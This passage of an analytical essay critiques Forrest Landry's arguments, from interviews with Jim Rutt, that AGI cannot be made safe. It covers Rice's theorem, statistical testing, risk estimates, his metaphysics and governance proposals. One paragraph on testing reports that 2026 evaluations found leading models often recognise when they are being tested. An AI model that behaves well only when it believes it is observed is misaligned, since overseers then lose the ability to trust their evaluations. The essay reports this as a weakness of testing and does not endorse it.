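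The ten-minute window weakens the claim, because a machine can take only a finite number of steps and receive only a finite amount of input in that time. In principle, someone could run every possible case on an isolated copy and see what happens. There would be far too many cases to try in practice, but that limit doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

Landry therefore needs a further premise, that no usable model of the system exists. He defends it by calling AI fundamentally chaotic, and compares predicting it to adding up an infinite series that never settles on a value, so that further work brings no better approximation. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also uses theorems by Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable. But a system can be unpredictable in detail and still allow good estimates. Nobody can forecast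 the weather in London for a particular day next July, but snow is very unlikely. Landry would have to show that AGI allows no estimate of this kind, which Rice's theorem does not do.

### Bridges and mass testing

Rutt, who had taken some civil engineering courses, objected that nobody can guarantee that a bridge is safe either. No one designs a bridge to survive a 500-mile-an-hour wind or an impossibly large earthquake directly underneath, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in 1940. Engineers reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use, and Rutt thought they should treat AI the same way, as an engineering problem rather than a mathematical one.

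Landry replied that engineers have equations for the forces in a bridge and know that a real bridge will behave much like their model of it, but have nothing comparable for AI. This is a good argument against deploying AGI now, but it rests on what engineers currently know, which can improve. Bridge engineers learned partly by studying the Tacoma Narrows collapse and testing later designs in wind tunnels. Engineers might not be able to learn from an AGI failure in the same way, because it could kill everyone.

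Rutt then suggested that even if nobody understands how a language model works internally, developers could send it a million test inputs and collect statistics on its outputs. The models of the time seemed well suited to this because they passed data through once and kept no memory. Some image generators also let users fix the random seed and get exactly the same picture every time.

If a million independent tests produced no failure, one could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about three in a million. But this holds only for inputs like those tested, and even at that rate, a system used a billion times a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day.

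Landry agreed with the general idea but said the statistics stop being reliable once outputs influence later inputs. For example, people publish what a chatbot wrote, and the next model trains on it. Such loops can be fast, as when Google's AlphaGo learned within days from games against itself. Landry expects these loops to settle into stable patterns, and thinks nobody can tell in advance whether any of them would be catastrophic. Testers might also be measuring the wrong thing. A test of whether answers are accurate, for example, won't detect a slow build-up of toxic metals around chip plants.

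This is the stronger part of Landry's case. Developers can retest each new model and include some of the feedback by testing it as an agent or alongside other models, but they can't run a century of industrial change in advance. Testing has another weakness that Landry didn't raise. Evaluations in 2026 found that leading models often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

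### An AGI that prevents the harm itself

A commenter in *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, a forum discussion of the interviews and of a post by Ellen, objects that an aligned AI could deal with the danger itself. If one AI became more powerful than everyone else and cared about people, it would notice that selection was pushing its machinery towards conditions that kill humans, and choose a different policy. Because it had no rivals, its own decisions could shape the world rather than competition. The commenter adds that it could design a robust successor, with error-correcting codes that keep its goals intact until the end of the universe.

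Ellen replies that the commenter is assuming what is in dispute. To stay aligned, the AI would have to keep sensing the world, modelling it, comparing results with its values and correcting mistakes. Its sensors and processors are finite and far less complex than the world they interact with. Checking also takes time, during which a faulty component keeps having effects, and the checking components have side effects of their own. Ellen compares this to a rat infected with *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. The rat is vastly more capable than the parasite but doesn't find and remove it.

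The commenter is right about stored data. If a computer keeps three copies of a bit and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about three times in a trillion. More copies reduce the error further. But this works because what must be preserved is specified in advance. Ellen's objection is strong here because an error-correcting code can keep a goal unchanged for a very long time without detecting that the goal was wrong to begin with, or that a new cooling fluid is bad for fish.

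Ellen goes too far, however, in asking the AI to track every side effect of its hardware. A thermostat keeps a room warm without following each molecule of air. An AI that wanted people to survive could monitor what they need, such as oxygen, clean water and a safe temperature, and step in when these began to change. Ellen replies that people also depend on countless conditions that are harder to measure. That is true, and people took decades to act on the harm from lead in petrol. But they did discover the harm and remove the lead without tracking every atom.

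Ellen frames the question well by asking whether AGI can have as much control as it needs. Showing that control is incomplete doesn't settle this, because control of bridges and aircraft is incomplete too. One would have to show that some lethal change must always escape notice or become unstoppable before anyone notices it. Ellen's post omits the formal reasoning for brevity and does not show this. The commenter's argument has an equally large gap, since nobody knows how to make the first AI reliably aligned or why it should end up in charge.

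### The risk over a thousand years

Towards the end of the first conversation, Landry asked whether the risk over the next millennium could be less than 99.99%. Elsewhere he called the outcome a certainty. Ellen also reports Landry's estimate that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Landry did not show how he arrived at either number.

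If the risk is constant, a 99.99% risk over 1,000 years is about 0.92% a year, 9% over ten years and 60% over a hundred.

The table shows how far the total drops if the yearly risk starts at 0.92% and then falls at different speeds.

| Yearly risk | Total after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 9% | 60% | 99.99% |
| Halves every 100 years | 9% | 49% | 74% |
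| Halves every 50 years | 8% | 39% | 49% |
| Halves every 10 years | 7% | 13% | 13% |

In the last row, nearly all the risk comes in the first few decades. The total can stay below certainty forever if the yearly risks add up to a finite sum, as in the kind of series that Landry said does settle on a value. Landry would expect the yearly risk to grow as machinery spreads, which would bring the total close to certainty sooner. His estimate therefore assumes that nothing can bring the yearly risk down, so it can't serve as evidence for that claim.

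Rutt pointed out that other people gave much lower figures, which he took from a post the blogger Scott Alexander had published a few days earlier, in early 2023. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the risk at 2%, the philosopher William MacAskill at 3%, and the median machine learning researcher at 5 to 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, put it at 90% or more.

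Landry said the gap existed because the others were using incomplete models. In his view, they consider how companies and markets will behave and whether a superintelligent machine will pursue a harmful goal, but leave out substrate-needs convergence. He said he was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky because he accepted Yudkowsky's reasons and had more of his own.

Part of the gap may come from the length of time. Rutt gave no period for the other estimates, but if 5% were the risk for each century, the risk would reach 40% over a millennium. A second route to disaster would raise the total further, by an amount that depends on how likely the argument for that route is to be right. Someone who put the other dangers at 3% and gave Landry's argument a 20% chance of being correct would arrive at about 22%. To reach 99.99% because of Landry's argument, one would have to believe there was at most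 about one chance in 10,000 that any of its steps was wrong. The step from Rice's theorem to the failure of all engineering is far less certain than that.

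## The case for not building AGI and its philosophical basis

In the first conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Landry argued that once self-maintaining machinery starts to evolve, no engineering method can stop it. He concluded that any remedy must come from outside engineering, and the only one he could think of was for people to agree not to start building AGI. He compared AGI to the nuclear war in an old film, evidently *WarGames*, where the only way to win is not to play.

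What counts as starting is unclear. Landry thinks companies are already automating the work of building AI, so in one sense the process is under way, but he doesn't think it is too late to stop. Rutt imagined founding a crackpot religion that persuaded everyone to switch off the electricity in 2035, and Landry agreed that this would work in the short term. The point of no return must therefore come later, when machines can run their own supply chains and people can no longer shut them off. Landry wants to stop well before then because he expects the change to be too gradual for anyone to notice.

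Landry also drew on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Life like ours may hardly ever arise, in which case people undervalue it, or civilisations may arise often but rarely last, in which case ours needs to act quickly. Landry concluded that people should protect life on Earth either way. That is a reason for caution in general, but AGI is an odd explanation for why we see no aliens, because machines that had killed their makers and gone on expanding ought to be at least as visible as the makers were.

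### What people would give up

Rutt presented the case for building AGI by citing Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term. Goertzel calls AGI the last invention humanity will need to make, because it could work out new physics, design proteins and run the economy better than we do. Landry agreed that AGI could do anything possible, but he called its benefits wholly illusory because he denied that it would do any of this for our sake.

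Calling AGI's benefits "illusory" is too strong, because a drug designed by an AGI in 2040 would still cure the people who took it, even if machines ruined the atmosphere in 2500. Landry allows that AGI might look beneficial for a short time, so the claim amounts to saying that the loss would dwarf the gains. That follows from the danger and is not a separate reason to fear AGI. The claim also depends on caring about distant descendants, since someone who cared mainly about the next 50 years could accept every step of the argument and still want AGI. Landry wants people to love living on Earth 1,500 years from now. He says that a company with powerful AI might harm him and his children, whereas AGI would end the whole family tree.

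Landry would keep the useful kinds of narrow AI, and use other technology to repair ecosystems that technology has damaged. In the second conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, he said that giving up all technology at once would leave nature disabled by the harm already done. He gave the example, which he admitted was wild, of building mountains in the North African desert so that the winds bring rain and the land turns green.

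The plan to move rain into a desert would take earthmoving on a scale nobody has attempted, and it could do harm elsewhere. For instance, wind carries Saharan dust across the Atlantic, and the phosphorus in it fertilises the Amazon. The plan also relies on predicting the atmosphere, which is the textbook example of a chaotic system. If good estimates are enough for this plan, Landry needs to explain why they could never be enough for AGI.

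### Choice, change and causation

Landry's confidence in collective choice comes from a philosophy he worked out long before these interviews. The biographical page *Forrest Landry* traces it to a vow he made at sixteen to go into the forest alone. He came away convinced that no spiritual tradition combined depth of feeling with formal precision, and spent decades developing a system that did, which became the book *An Immanent Metaphysics*. He explained it to Rutt in two episodes of The Jim Rutt Show. *EP96 Forrest Landry on Immanent Metaphysics* (2020) covers the self and the nature of choice, and *EP109 Forrest Landry on Immanent Metaphysics* (2021) covers causality, determinism and the axioms. According to a machine-made summary on Tubegraph, Landry does this work to help with important choices, including those about existential risk and the design of civilisations.

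Landry, in *idm axioms*, a page of extracts from the book, claims that every domain rests on exactly three basic concepts, which always relate to one another in the same way. He calls their roles the immanent, the omniscient and the transcendent, and states three axioms:

- The immanent is more fundamental than the omniscient and the transcendent, which are conjugate, or paired.
- The roles follow one another in a cycle. A class of the transcendent (a general context) comes before an instance of the immanent (a specific part). The immanent precedes the omniscient in the same way, and the omniscient precedes the transcendent.
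- The three are distinct, inseparable and non-interchangeable.

Landry doesn't cite these axioms when he discusses AI with Rutt, but the third seems to lie behind what he says about choice, change and causation. Change happens in the world whatever anybody does. Causation is what engineers work with, in systems where given inputs lead to given outputs. Choice depends on what people want and value. Landry says people have become very skilful with causation but not with choice, and can't make up for this by giving their choices to machinery. The argument appears to go like this:

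1. An algorithm is a causal process, because its inputs and rules determine its outputs.
2. Choice and causation are not interchangeable, so no causal process can do the work of choice.
3. An algorithm can therefore carry out somebody's choice but can't replace it.

Many philosophers would reject the second step. Compatibilists since David Hume have held that choosing is itself a causal process, in which a person's reasons and wishes cause their actions. Brains, like machines, turn inputs into outputs, so if a brain can choose, Landry has to explain what it has that no machine could have. Calling the concepts non-interchangeable only restates the claim. He doesn't keep to the strict version himself. In the first conversation he said that machines make choices and can't avoid doing so, and in the second he contrasted machine choices with human ones.

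A weaker version, that people who hand a decision to a machine still have to choose its goal, is easier to believe. Rutt had already accepted this when he said that people would set the goals of a planned economy. But the weaker version gives no reason to think that human choice can achieve something that no causal process can.

### Love and weapons

Civilization Emerging's *An Immanent Metaphysics* reproduces a book description that reduces the whole system to the aphorism "Love is That Which Enables Choice". Landry's company Magic Flight prints the aphorism on the back of its vaporizers. This definition of love is the opposite of Landry's definition of a weapon.

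In his interview with Rutt, Landry applied the aphorism to the choices of people and other living things, not to those of machines. Companies pay employees to make choices for them, and he thinks much of the excitement about AI comes from the prospect of no longer having to pay employees. He was glad that looms took over drudgery, but said the benefits had to include giving people back their choices, which the factory owners had no reason to do.

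The aphorism suggests judging any technology by whether it leaves people with more or fewer choices. This test gives no clear answer when one person's choices conflict with another's. For example, translation software lets a tourist talk to almost anyone but may put an interpreter out of work.

Landry defines a weapon as a causal system for suppressing choices, and a ban on AGI would also fit that definition. Governments could enforce a ban only with inspectors, courts and some way of tracking chips, which together would form a system for suppressing the choices of people who want to build AGI. Landry could reply that the ban would protect far more choices than it removed. But he would then be weighing some choices against others, and his definitions don't explain how to do that.

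### Communities, institutions and a group of sixteen

Landry distinguishes communities, in which people act out of care for one another, from institutions, which run on hierarchy and transactions. People can keep track of only a limited number of relationships, often put at about 150 (Dunbar's number). Institutions make up for that limit by replacing personal trust with roles, procedures and payments. Rutt thinks markets and governments have been displacing face-to-face communities rapidly since about 1870, while Landry traces the displacement back to the first cities of Sumer.

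Landry's long-term remedy is to separate business from government, as many countries separate church and state. He thinks commercial incentives corrupt collective decisions and keep producing existential risks. He did not explain to Rutt how to achieve this separation, though he mentioned his own work on governance as a step towards it.

The best-developed part of that work concerns groups of up to about sixteen people. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 153*, Landry describes three ways for a group to make decisions and combines them so that each makes up for the others' faults.

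| Way of deciding | Strength | Weakness | Use in Landry's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Produces very good decisions | Takes a great deal of talking | Settles values, membership and who does what |
| Meritocracy, or hierarchy by role | Responds quickly | Leaders may serve themselves | Handles dealings with the outside world |
| Democracy | Reduces a decision to a few options | Splits the group and hides power over the ballot | Removes a leader or suspends a heated discussion |

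Suppose sixteen people run a farm together. They agree by consensus on who will survey the fields and how much authority that person has. The surveyor then directs the work. If a majority of all the members lose confidence, they can vote to cancel the role, which Rutt compared to pressing a red button. The group then decides by consensus what to do next, so even members who lost the vote have a say. Landry derives this rotation from the second axiom.

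It is a sensible design, and a farm could use it without believing any of the axioms. Scaling it up is much harder. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, which is 120 pairs for sixteen people, 19,900 for two hundred, and about 3 × 10¹⁹ for eight billion. Landry knows the method has limits. The show notes for The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 153 Forrest Landry on Small Group Method* (2022) list a layered architecture for governing larger communities, including one that emerges past 200 people. He told Rutt in 2023 that nobody had yet shown that wise large-scale choices were possible, but that psychology had only recently advanced far enough for people to design for them.

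Consensus also favours the existing rule. As Rutt pointed out, if fifteen members want to change a rule and one refuses, the rule stays. A world that had banned AGI by consensus could keep the ban easily, because one objector could block its repeal. No such ban exists, so the same procedure would let a single country prevent one. Enforcement would also be harder, since the rest of the world could not take AGI away from a country with an army nearly as easily as a farm can take a job away from its surveyor.

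### How much depends on the metaphysics

The arguments from substrate-needs convergence and Rice's theorem do not depend on the three axioms, so a biologist can assess the first and a mathematician can check the second without taking any view on the immanent. The metaphysics matters when Landry rules out every causal tool and then relies on people's collective choice. If human choice is also a causal process, his objections to engineering may also apply to social coordination. For example, nobody can list all the inputs to a parliament, model its internal workings, or guarantee that it will keep a ban for a thousand years.

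A simpler reason for preferring a halt doesn't require human choice to escape causation. Engineers trying to make AGI safe have to anticipate what an extremely capable machine will do, whereas inspectors trying to prevent AGI can look for chip factories and very large data centres, which are hard to hide. This reason weakens if developers learn to build AGI with much less hardware.

A halt would also have to last. Landry told Rutt that barriers leak because everything fails eventually, and that must apply to bans too. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But people could repair a breach if inspectors caught it before the machines could manage without people. If they caught nine in ten breaches in time, the yearly risk would fall to 0.1%, and the ban's chance of lasting a thousand years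 would rise to about 37%.

### The competition that a halt must overcome

The main difficulty is that the multipolar traps Landry blames for pushing companies and armies towards AGI would also push them to break an agreement not to build it. His most practical answer is persuasion. When Rutt cast him as Plato's philosopher king and asked what to do, Landry said he wanted the arguments to be much better known. He said listeners could post extracts for people who care about their children or their jobs, and other experts could stop giving the public false confidence.

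A simple game shows what persuasion could achieve. Two countries each decide whether to build AGI. The table gives one country's payoffs, where *L* is the harm it expects to suffer if either country builds AGI.

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 − *L* |
| Build | 4 − *L* | 2 − *L* |

If *L* is zero, a country does better by building, whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If *L* is more than 1, a country that trusts its rival not to build does better by holding back too, because 3 is then more than 4 − *L*. Persuading countries of the danger could therefore help. But a country that expects its rival to build still does better by building, because the harm comes either way. Both countries need to believe in the danger and have a way to check that the other has stopped.

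Substrate-needs convergence is slow, which makes it harder to persuade governments to hold back. Landry expects its serious effects to take a century or so, and governments tend to give less weight to distant losses. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss of 100 that is a century away counts as about 5 today, which is enough to make holding back worthwhile in the table. At 5% it counts as less than 1, and building becomes the better choice again. A government that feared sudden death from a superintelligence would have a much stronger motive to stop, though Landry considers that scenario less likely.

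### Slow culture and fast machines

Rutt thought Landry was right about the direction, but that culture was changing far more slowly than AI. He guessed that at most a few hundred thousand people were making progress towards the culture Landry described. Meanwhile, GPT-5 seemed about a year away, with something unimaginable to follow by 2027 or 2028. Rutt compared humanity to 12-year-olds who have found their grandfather's machine gun in the attic, and suggested that we might stop until we grow up.

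Landry answered that he hoped people would close the gap between what they can do and what they should do. He said they could start by noticing whether AI frightens or excites them and asking what that reveals about their values. They could also learn from people who have outgrown the pursuit of power, and give indigenous people a say in decisions that affect ecosystems. Rutt repeated that none of this would be close to ready by 2027 or 2028. Landry replied that enough pain might make people rise up, and that it might help if they became more afraid of what they were losing.

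Fear can spread faster than wisdom, but frightened governments also build weapons, and Rutt expected military rivalry to be one of the main forces behind AI. Landry's hopes are also hard to reconcile with the two men's agreement, 17 days earlier, that humans are about the stupidest creatures that could have developed technology. Rutt expected GPT-5 earlier than its August 2025 release, but he has been right so far about how slowly culture changes.

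A few days before the second conversation, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Rutt had signed it, although he didn't expect a pause to happen. He hoped a pause would let open-source developers catch up with the big companies, since it wouldn't affect anyone who hadn't yet matched GPT-4. Landry did not endorse or reject the letter. When asked how a better-designed civilisation would make such decisions, he returned to relationships of care on a large scale.

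A six-month pause would make little difference to a danger that Landry measures in centuries, except perhaps as practice for a longer halt. Rutt signed the letter because he wanted powerful models to spread among many developers, which could make a lasting halt harder by leaving more people to persuade and inspect. He compared this spread to personal computers taking power away from the owners of mainframes. Landry said that the internet had also empowered ordinary people at first, before companies such as Facebook and Google centralised it again. The labs didn't pause, and Elon Musk, who had also signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

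As of late 2026, international efforts fall well short of a halt to AGI development. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to work together to understand the risks but set no limits on what anyone could build. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supports international oversight of AI, but no treaty stops a country from building AGI.
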